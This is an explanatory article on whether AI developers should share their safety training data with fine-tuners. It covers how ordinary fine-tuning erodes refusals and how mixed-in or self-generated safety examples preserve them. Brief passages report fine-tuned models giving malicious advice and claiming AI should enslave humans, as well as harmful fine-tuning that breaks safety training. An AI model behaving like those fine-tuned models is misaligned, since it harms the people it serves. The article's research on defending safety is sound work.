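# Should Developers Share Alignment Training Data with Those Who Fine-Tune Their Models?

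## What alignment training data is and who wants it

Alignment training data are the examples, comparisons and prompts that a developer uses to shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned general language skills. Some of these data teach the model how to respond to safety-related requests, such as questions about a dangerous drug dose or how to get into another person's email. Hospitals, companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless, and one remedy is to mix in the developer's safety examples. Most developers keep those examples private, including most of those who give the model itself away. Whether developers should share them with fine-tuners, and on what terms, is an open question in AI governance.

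### From raw text to a chat model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, which training adjusts. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, that was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not consistently answer questions and has little tendency to refuse dangerous ones.

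Post-training is the set of stages that turn a base model into a chat model. It took about nine of the roughly 56 days that Ai2 spent on its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a reply it considers good, and trains the model to assign that reply a higher probability. In a safety example, the request is risky or borderline. Suppose a user writes that her mother's sleeping tablets have stopped working and asks whether she can give her mother two tonight. The reply advises against a second tablet until a pharmacist or the prescriber agrees, explains that sedatives can slow breathing, and lists the signs that call for an ambulance. It does not flatly refuse, and a dataset containing only refusals would teach the model to turn away users like her.

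Developers now produce such pairs largely by machine. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA does this for one of its language models. The company starts from unsafe prompts, wraps them in protective wording, applies several refusal strategies, and then uses a classifier to remove replies that are still unsafe. For a larger model in the same family, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an earlier step that sorts each request into one of several classes, each with a prescribed kind of response. These decisions about what kind of reply a request deserves are a good part of what a safety set contains, and a fine-tuner who writes replies from scratch has to make them again.

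Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For example, a ward clerk might ask how to read a colleague's email while the colleague is on leave. The developer would mark a reply that suggests asking the IT department for delegated access as better than one that suggests trying the colleague's birthday as the password. Ai2 and many others train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. The rejected replies stay in the dataset, so a preference dataset about safety contains bad advice by design.

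In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts without replies. The model generates several attempts at each prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model is asked how many milligrams a patient takes in a day if they take a 250 mg tablet every eight hours, and is told to put only the number on the last line. An attempt earns one point if its last line is 750 and zero otherwise. Safety prompts rarely have an answer key like this, so their scores have to come from a classifier or a written rubric. Developers still include them, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model from June 2026, lists safety among the subjects of the model's reinforcement learning.

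Outsiders can measure what each training stage adds only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions of the model, as Ai2 does. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and recorded each version's harmful score, the percentage of replies that a grader marks as unsafe. The base model scored 39.0%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 3.0%, preference training raised it again, and the finished Instruct model scored 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second test, AILuminate, the base model scored 35.4%, the supervised version 4.8% and the finished one 9.8%. So for this model, nearly all of the gain came during supervised fine-tuning. It is harder to tell how much of it came from the safety examples in particular, because the same stage also taught the model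 to follow instructions in the first place.

### The safety part and the rest

Researchers also use "alignment data" in a wider sense. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) apply the term to any targeted collection that steers a model's behaviour, including data for mathematics and long-document reading. They say developers usually treat such data as a significant competitive asset. That is a fair description of a mathematics dataset, but it is much less obviously true of a few thousand polite answers about sleeping tablets. People arguing about sharing can quickly misunderstand each other if one side means the first kind of data and the other means the second.

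The published recipes show how differently sized the two are. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses Ai2's procedure, reprints the composition of the Olmo 3 post-training sets, which hold about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Some of the rows:

| Source set | What it teaches | Supervised examples | Preference pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolci Instruct Tool Use | calling software tools | 227,579 | none |
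| Dolci Instruct Python Algorithms | programming | 186,345 | 24,096 |
| Dolci Instruct Precise IF | following exact instructions | 136,833 | 35,057 |
| Dolci Instruct OpenThought3+ Science | science | 99,268 | 26,134 |
| CoCoNot | when not to comply | 10,957 | 2,203 |

CoCoNot is only one of the safety sources in the mix, but the proportions look similar elsewhere. For a smaller NVIDIA model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 4,000 safety examples beside 497,000 for instruction-following and 822,000 for conversations in which the model uses tools. The model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) published with the weights, lists one safety set of 44,091 samples and another of 132,067 translated ones. Together they make up less than 2% of the roughly 9.8 million post-training samples that the card counts by language. (Two further sets, on malicious code and on hidden instructions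 planted in documents, have no stated size.)

A developer could therefore, in principle, share its safety examples and keep its mathematics and coding data private, though the separation would not be perfect. To replace Olmo 3's safety training with its own, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) deleted every row from WildGuardMix, a public safety collection, and then any remaining reply that opened with a refusal, because the labels alone did not identify everything to be removed. Some of the material is also already public. The prompts behind the 4,000 examples in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* come from four existing collections, including Red-Team-2K and Harmful Tasks. Where a private set has a similar origin, outsiders mainly lack the replies and the selection of prompts.

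### Who fine-tunes, and on whose computers

A hospital might want a model to turn ward notes into discharge letters in its own format. General chat models do this passably, but they get the hospital's abbreviations wrong and put the medication list in the wrong place. The hospital could train a model on thousands of its old notes, paired with the letters doctors wrote from them, using the same supervised method that the developer used. None of those letters would show how to respond when a user asks for something dangerous, so the hospital would have to find safety examples elsewhere if it wanted its training data to cover that too.

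Developers expect this kind of use and advertise their models for it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), the card for a model released in August 2026, recommends the full-precision version for customisation and adaptation to a particular domain. Not all fine-tuners are institutions with a compliance office. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called Pongsasit offers *nemotron-3-sfted*, a version of Nemotron 3 Nano further trained on the English part of a safety set that NVIDIA publishes separately. The safety examples were the purpose of that training, whereas the hospital would want to mix a small proportion of them in with its letters.

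The hospital can fine-tune a model in two ways. It can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available, and train it on its own machines, where the patient records stay. Or it can upload its examples to a fine-tuning service. The developer then trains a private copy of the model, and the hospital sends requests to that copy over the internet without holding the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who serves a model from its own computers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had turned out excessively flattering and had encouraged self-harm. It can't withdraw downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million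 times a month when the paper was written. A fine-tuning service can also add safety examples to the hospital's data without showing them to anyone. If the hospital fine-tunes downloaded weights itself, it can only add examples that it has.

### What developers publish now

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) write in *GR-SAP* that developers rarely disclose their original alignment data, even for open-weight models. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, and tested substitutes for this data. They could compare the substitutes with the developer's original data only for OLMo 2, because the other three models came without their training sets.

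OLMo 2 remains the usual test bed for this reason. Barbero and colleagues count 939,000 supervised examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 reinforcement-learning prompts in its post-training data, all of which Ai2 offers free of charge. In late 2025 Ai2 published a separate dataset for each post-training stage of Olmo 3, under the name Dolci, along with the intermediate models, code and training logs. It released Olmo Hybrid, another fully open model with 7 billion parameters, in March 2026. An organisation that picks one of these models can add its own data to the developer's mix and retrain, as VentureBeat reported of Olmo 3, as well as fine-tune the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and LLM360 as other projects that publish data along with weights.

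These are all research efforts with fairly small models. NVIDIA is a more telling case because it is a large company and its Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. In the technical report, NVIDIA announces the release of weights, data, training recipes and reinforcement-learning environments. But according to the model card, the release covers "major portions" of the fine-tuning corpus, and much of the code, mathematics and multilingual data requires approval to access. The card also names private datasets, some of which belong to other companies. NVIDIA does not appear to be withholding its safety data, since its guide to its open datasets has a separate collection for safety, refusals and content moderation. According to the card, NVIDIA generated the 44,091-sample safety set with the help of open models from Google and OpenAI, so not much in it can be a trade secret.

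Developers of most widely used open-weight families release much less. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* observed that most models marketed as open source come as weights only, without the datasets or training process, and that the best open-weight reasoning models at the time, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, were mostly Chinese. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba also has not published a base model for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

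The broadest survey of all this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which annually scores AI companies on 100 indicators, including whether outsiders can access or replicate the training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the mean score in the latest edition was 41, down 17 points in a year, and that training data remained as opaque as before. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) finds a split among developers of open models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more influence, averaged 30.

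Going by the list of models in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index left out three relevant developers, Ai2, NVIDIA and Moonshot, and it judged OpenAI on o3, a closed model, rather than gpt-oss. Its data indicators cover training data in general, so a company could score badly on them and still publish a decent safety dataset, though there is little sign that companies do this.

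### Four ways to share

A developer that wants fine-tuners to benefit from its safety examples has roughly four options:

- With open release, it publishes the examples for anyone to download and use.
- With a licence, anyone may download them, but only by accepting terms on what they do with the data and perhaps with any model they train on them.
- With gated access, the developer gives the data only to applicants whom it has reviewed and approved, and who accept conditions.
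- With training by the developer, the fine-tuner sends in its own data, and the developer runs the training and mixes in the safety examples itself.

Ai2's Dolci sets are an open release. NVIDIA's pre-training data provides an example of licence conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained on some of this data, warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on one particular set takes on requirements from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because models from those families generated much of the text. Some gates are much stricter than others. For some of its pre-training data, NVIDIA asks users only to share their contact details, which keeps a record of who has the files but would stop hardly anyone from getting them. If the developer does the training, nobody else receives the safety examples, but the hospital has to send its discharge letters to the developer.

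## How fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour and how safety examples preserve it

Suppose the hospital downloads an open-weight model and trains it on 9,000 sets of ward notes, each paired with the discharge letter a doctor wrote from them. As in the developer's own supervised training, each step adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the real letters slightly more probable. Training reduces the task loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those tokens' probabilities. This loss depends only on the letters. If an adjustment makes the letters more probable but also makes the model more likely to explain how to get into a colleague's email, the task loss still falls, and nothing in the data pushes the weights back. Such side effects are hard to avoid because the same weights produce both kinds of reply.

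Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary data can do this. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The harmful score, in this case the share of replies with the worst grade, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggest two causes. The model may simply forget its earlier training, and a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer may also teach it to comply. (Many papers call the harmful score an attack success rate. Graders and thresholds differ, so the numbers are only comparable within a paper.)

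The problem persists in somewhat newer models and with narrower tasks. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven tasks, using two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The higher rate usually gave better results on the task and a much larger loss of safety. A hospital that adjusts its settings until the letters look best would therefore tend to choose settings that make the model less safe, and wouldn't notice unless it also ran a safety test. Earlier work had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident, but Zhang and colleagues think that work relied on low learning rates and on models that were unusually safe to begin with.

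### The first few words of a refusal

Briefly fine-tuning a model on summarising or arithmetic can damage its safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to safety training acting mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to start its replies with "I cannot", its harmfulness score fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. Pre-training text contains enough refusals for a base model to continue one. Safety training can therefore produce good test results by changing little beyond the opening words. This seems to be mostly what it does, since the base and chat models' probabilities on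 harmful replies differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Fine-tuning can therefore weaken safety behaviour just by changing how the model begins its replies. For example, a discharge letter in the training data starts with a name and a date, never with "I cannot". When the researchers trained the chat model on deliberately harmful data, the first tokens of each reply had the strongest effect on the weights. They suspect that early tokens matter in harmless fine-tuning too.

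Their best evidence comes from changing the loss so that it strongly resisted movement away from the original model's probabilities on the first five tokens, and only weakly after that. Ordinary training on SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised Llama 2's harmful score from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the changed loss, the score rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good (50.1 against 51.7 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries). The loss in mathematics was larger, with accuracy of 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This method needs no safety examples, which weakens the case that fine-tuners must have them. Gemma 1.1 7B hardly lost any safety on the same tasks even with ordinary training, so the damage also depends a good deal on the model.

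The wording of refusals may also matter. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. About half of its replies to the harmful ones began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among the other replies appeared about 1% of the time. They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a reply that addressed the particular request. The model learned both fixed sentences in much the same way, within about 100 steps. They conclude that a stock refusal is only loosely connected to the meaning of the request, which makes it easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

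If so, safety examples with specific replies should last longer, and they do, up to a point. The researchers trained a Mistral 7B base model on safety examples built from SORRY-Bench requests, then continued with ordinary data:

| Type of safety reply | Harmful score after safety training | After further ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| The dataset's own replies | 18.3% | 73.2% |
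| Natural replies to the specific request | 10.5% | 70.1% |

A model that gives harmful replies to 70% of such requests is not safe, so better wording cannot replace safety examples in the later training. Better wording does give a developer's replies some value, because the replies are mainly what outsiders lack when the prompts are already public.

### Damage that a refusal test misses

Fine-tuning can also misalign a model that still refuses harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% when they fine-tuned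 the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The effect seems to come from examples in which the assistant serves the user badly without saying so, so training on accurate discharge letters should be fairly low-risk. But other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, so a hospital has some reason to check the quality of its training data.

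These models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. A hospital that tested only for refusals could therefore miss the problem, and adding more refusals to the training data would mostly reinforce a behaviour the model had kept.

### The mixed objective

The simplest way to protect refusals is to put safety examples into the same dataset as the letters. Let r be the mixing ratio, the share of safety examples in that dataset. If the training program draws examples at random, it is on average reducing

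(1 − r) × task loss + r × safety loss

where the safety loss is the same kind of average, taken over the safety examples. Dividing by 1 − r does not change which weights give the smallest total, and leaves

task loss + λ × safety loss, with λ = r / (1 − r).

If the hospital adds 1,000 safety examples to its 9,000 letters, r is 0.1 and λ is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, which is the number of safety examples divided by the number of task examples. A change in the weights that raises the safety loss by 0.9 then still lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.1. The safety examples therefore penalise forgetting without ruling it out, and at this ratio the penalty is fairly small.

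The mixing ratio also determines how often the model trains on safety examples. With batches of 64, a ratio of 0.1 puts six or seven safety examples in a typical batch, and almost every batch has at least one. At a ratio of 0.01, about half the batches have none.

So far, we have counted each example equally. Some training programs average the loss over tokens instead, which gives long replies more weight. If the letters are 600 tokens long and the safety replies are 60, the effective λ in the hospital's case drops from 0.11 to 0.011. The hospital could compensate by repeating the safety examples or multiplying their loss.

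In another experiment, Qi, Panda and colleagues directly set the balance between safety examples and ordinary instructions, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which corresponds to a λ of 0.25. They wrote 256 safety examples in which the reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. To keep the model useful, they paired the ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers. When they made the original Llama 2 7B Chat start with the first five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. After this training, it did so in 2.8%. The new model also remained slightly safer after later fine-tuning on harmless data. They had to add the examples to the finished chat model because Meta had not published its alignment procedure, so they could not repeat it with the new examples included.

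### Dose and quality

λ describes how hard the safety examples pull, but says nothing about whether they pull in a useful direction. In their 2023 experiments, Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed a public safety set into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 safety examples the harmful score came down from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% of the original model. Quadrupling the dose had done nothing measurable. They point out that OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that supervised examples alone may not get it back to the same level.

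*DataRx* is the more thorough test, since it varies the source of the examples and the way of choosing them. The seven tasks were two kinds of mathematics, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical questions, programming and translation, with roughly 7,000 to 10,000 training examples each. To each task the researchers added one safety example per hundred task examples, so only about 70 to 100 in all. The examples came from one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. The researchers picked them at random or with a selection method of their own, and averaged the harmful score over three sets of harmful requests:

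| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models worse than no safety examples did. The researchers blame noise in the data collection. In one of the examples that their method ranked lowest, somebody asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the supposedly safe reply goes along with the idea. Fewer than a hundred random examples nearly tripled Llama 3's harmful score, so a fine-tuner who samples from a well-known safety dataset in good faith can make a model much less safe.

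The selection method looks for examples that would teach the model something it does not already do. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations on 100 refusals and 100 harmful replies. A new reply's refusal score is its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful reply, averaged over the model's layers. For each candidate example, they subtracted the score of the model's own reply from the score of the dataset's reply, and kept the candidates with the largest difference. On a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own half-hearted reply scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24. On a question about robbing the Louvre, which the model already refused firmly, the gap was −0.02.

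The table doesn't isolate the effect of this ranking, because the method also discards everything except refusals of harmful requests. A simpler method in the same experiment kept only such refusals and balanced them across types of harm. It brought Llama 3 with BeaverTails from 59.2% down to 27.9%, about two thirds of the full method's improvement but still worse than adding no safety examples. With Aegis, the simpler method reached 6.0%, close to the full method's 4.3%. A fine-tuner with a decent collection of safety examples may therefore get most of the benefit without the ranking, which requires access to the model's internals and so wouldn't work through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

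The averages hide large differences between tasks. When Llama 3 was trained on school mathematics, adding random Aegis examples cut its harmful score from 31.0% to 5.4%, but when it was trained on code, the score fell only from 28.5% to 21.8%. The examples made almost no difference to the Mistral models trained on code or translation. With medical questions, the task closest to the hospital's, the same kind of mix lowered Llama 3's harmful score from 14.9% to 3.3% but raised Qwen2.5's from 17.5% to 27.1%. Even a good public collection can therefore raise the harmful score for some combinations of model and task, so the hospital would have to test its own combination.

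Adding more safety examples does not reliably fix the problem either. When the researchers varied the share of safety examples for the school mathematics task, larger shares of random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small share of Aegis examples helped a lot, but larger shares sometimes raised the harmful score again.

Wrongful refusals also generally increased as safety improved. The researchers measured these with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). This is a serious problem for a hospital, where many legitimate questions mention overdoses, sedatives or self-harm. It also depends partly on the choice of safety examples. A selection made up entirely of refusals includes nothing like the careful answer to the woman asking about her mother's sleeping tablets. Accuracy on the tasks themselves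 usually changed by less than about two percentage points.

### Repairing a model afterwards

The hospital could also train on its letters first, then restore the safety behaviour in a second round. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied this kind of repair under harsher conditions. They used deliberately harmful data to undo the safety training of open-weight chat models, then tried to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with several hundred preference pairs from publicly available safety datasets. They compared six training methods for both steps.

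Direct preference optimisation was generally the best at restoring Llama 3.1's safety, but it also reduced the model's general ability the most. The researchers think that supervised training teaches a model to copy the surface wording of safe replies, whereas training it to compare two replies teaches it something more general about which is safer. Most of the attempts to break Gemma 2's safety had failed, and some of the repair methods then made it less safe than it would have been without repair. When the researchers broke and repaired Llama 3.1 over several rounds, each repair tended to leave it slightly less safe than the one before.

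The study does not show whether repair is better or worse than mixing, because it did not compare them, and a hospital's letters are much milder than deliberately harmful data. In principle, mixing has an advantage because training can adjust the weights to suit both kinds of example at once. A later repair includes no letters unless the hospital adds some, so it can erode the new skill just as the letters eroded the old one. But repair is the only option for someone who receives a model that another party has already fine-tuned. Repair also changes what a developer would need to share, because preference training uses rejected replies, some of which are harmful.

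### Requests unlike the safety examples

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, ran an early test of how far the protection extends. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and mixed in 2,483 public safety examples, mostly single sentences asking for help with something harmful. They then tested the model with requests in the same style. Fine-tuning without the safety examples raised the harmful score to between 11% and 46%, depending on the template around each request. With the examples, the score was between 0.3% and 2.5%, and the model was about as safe as the original.

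They also wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. The original model gave harmful replies to 0–4% of these, and the model trained only on mathematics gave them to 22–41%. Adding the safety examples reduced this to 12–14%. The examples therefore removed more than half of the harmful replies, but the model still gave several times as many as the original. These figures come from single training runs, and all 100 requests end in variants of the same harmful request, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

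A different precaution that took less effort worked better on the same requests. The researchers trained without any safety instruction in the prompt and added one only when people used the model. Even with no safety examples, this kept the harmful score on the disguised requests at 5% with one training template and 1% with another. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was about 3 points lower with the first template (30.0% against 33.4% without the precaution) and 11 points lower with the second (21.8% against 33.1%), so the safer version lost much of the benefit of the training.

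Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a failure that generic safety examples barely reduce. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 questions and answers in which keeping or sharing data is good advice, such as preserving research data so that others can check a result. They then asked the models about situations where the same advice would violate someone's privacy, such as what an app should do with its users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model, while scores on broader alignment tests barely changed.

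The hospital's letters could plausibly have a similar effect. Each letter correctly gives another doctor the patient's full medication list, but a model trained on them might also include the list when asked to write to the patient's employer. No filter for harmful content would remove the letters, because there is nothing wrong with them.

The researchers added between 500 and 4,000 examples from a public safety collection and saw no reliable improvement, even when these outnumbered the task data four to one (λ = 4). Adding just 50 examples of good answers to the privacy questions themselves (λ = 0.05) brought the models back to about their original rates, so relevance mattered far more than quantity. However, the researchers knew which questions to cover because they had built the test, and they acknowledge that finding the vulnerable situations in advance is hard. They had also written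 most of the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. But a smaller check with 391 existing examples from Dolly, another public instruction set, found the same kind of spillover, this time into questions about fairness between groups.

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Bakman and colleagues tested a developer's original safety data, so they could not tell whether it covers more situations than these public collections or has the same gaps.

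## Whether the developer's own data works better than substitutes

The hospital can get safety examples without the developer's help, either by downloading a public collection or by having the model it is about to fine-tune write some. The developer's original data are worth asking for only if they protect the model better than these substitutes do. Fang and colleagues tested this most directly, using a method they call GR-SAP (generative replay for safety alignment preservation). They compared safety examples that each model had written itself with two public collections and, for OLMo 2, with the original data.

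### How a model writes its own safety examples

GR-SAP starts from a list of 38 topics, such as self-harm, weapons, financial crime and privacy violation. For each topic, the researchers falsely tell the model that it once refused a specific request on that subject, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the opening words of its answer, which the model completes with a plausible request. A model that has learned from many refused requests tends to produce similar ones. With 512 attempts per topic, this yields about 19,500 requests.

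The researchers then use a small second model to measure how predictable each request is. They discard the most and least predictable ones, which tend to be trivial or garbled. When two requests mean nearly the same thing, they keep only one. They also drop requests that have drifted from their topic.

Next, the model answers the remaining requests as if a user had sent them. WildGuard, a guard model (a separate model that classifies text as safe or harmful), checks the answers and typically flags fewer than 10%. For each flagged answer, the researchers show the original model the request again, tell it that the request is harmful, and ask it to refuse, then replace the flagged answer with the refusal. They draw half of the fine-tuning examples from these corrected cases, if there are enough, and half from the answers that were safe to begin with. Producing a full set takes about 13 minutes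 on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Results for four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical exam questions. The mixing ratio was 0.1, which meant about 700 to 1,000 safety examples per run, and they ran everything three times. They then put requests from four public safety datasets to each model and had WildGuard grade the replies. These are the harmful scores, averaged over the five tasks:

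| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Generated by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Original | 0.60% | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |

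BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe replies, but according to the appendix, the researchers removed every reply labelled unsafe before mixing. Its terrible results therefore came from replies labelled safe, which fits the finding in *DataRx* that some of these replies comply with harmful requests. The test even included requests from BeaverTails, which should have worked in its favour.

Aegis, which was cleaned in the same way, helped three of the four models but made OLMo 2 worse. The generated examples were the only substitute that did better than using no safety examples on all four models. They did slightly worse than Aegis on Mistral, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

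Accuracy on the tasks mostly stayed within a percentage point, except with Mistral. With generated examples, Mistral's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution. Both results varied a lot between runs, so a hospital that fine-tuned Mistral this way could get a less accurate model by chance.

Using more generated data made Llama 3 less safe on WildJailbreak, the hardest of the four test sets. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, its harmful score rose from 0.86% at a mixing ratio of 0.1 to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3. After competition mathematics, the score rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. The researchers suggest that a large volume of auxiliary data adds noise. Alternatively, the corrected answers may run out as the safety set grows, so that uncorrected ones make up more of it. The 8.07% was still below Llama 3's 10.50% before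 fine-tuning, but a fine-tuner who tripled the ratio for extra safety would have lost most of the benefit.

### What the comparison with original data can show

Generated examples did at least as well as original ones on OLMo 2, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuners don't need the original data, mainly because fine-tuning did so little harm to the model's safety. Fine-tuning without any safety examples raised its harmful score by 0.35 points. The original data brought the score back to exactly where it started, and the generated data took it 0.1 points lower. The generated data did better on all five tasks, but results with the original data typically varied by about 0.1 points between runs. A comparison on a model whose harmful score rises by 10 or 20 points would be much more informative.

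The generated data also contain information from outside the model. Training on Llama 3's uncorrected answers gave a harmful score of 5.91%, hardly better than the 6.28% with no safety examples. Dropping the answers that WildGuard flagged as harmful gave 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.58%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on WildGuard identifying the harmful answers. The 0.58% is also far below Llama 3's 3.73% before fine-tuning, so the corrected data added new safety training more than they preserved the old. OLMo 2 rarely gave unsafe answers, and correction made little difference to its score (0.55% without, 0.50% with). Its uncorrected score is the fairer comparison with the 0.60% for the original data, which were also uncorrected.

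WildGuard also graded the final replies, so a model that has learned to avoid whatever WildGuard flags will do well. The researchers compared WildGuard with a second guard model, Llama Guard 3, but only on the models before fine-tuning. The two ranked the models in the same order, though their scores for Mistral differed (37% against 24%). The choice of test requests probably helped the original data, since two of the four test sets come from the same collections as OLMo 2's safety examples. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

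OLMo 2's original data are the safety examples in its instruction data, which come from CoCoNot, WildGuard's training set and WildJailbreak. They may have worked better than Aegis and BeaverTails because OLMo 2 had already been trained on them, or because they are better datasets. Mixing them into Llama 3's fine-tuning data would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Fang and colleagues used them only on OLMo 2. If their quality explains the result, a hospital can already download a good dataset for whatever model it uses.

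Finally, they used the version of OLMo 2 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't show whether a developer's preference pairs or reinforcement-learning prompts would do more for a finished chat model.

### Replaying a model's own answers

Research on forgetting in general gives some reason to expect self-generated examples to work well. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small models new facts from biomedical articles and engineering documents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on five tests of general ability by an average of 28.1 points. Mixing in 9,600 general instructions reduced the loss to 7.5 points when they were paired with the instruction dataset's answers, and to 3.1 points when they were paired with each model's own earlier answers. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training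 on them hardly changes its weights, whereas someone else's answers also teach it a new style.

The dataset's answers in this experiment were not the developers' original data, so the result is mainly evidence against third-party collections. The result also concerns skills such as mathematics and following instructions. With safety examples, replaying a model's own answers includes replaying its unsafe ones, as happened with Llama 3.

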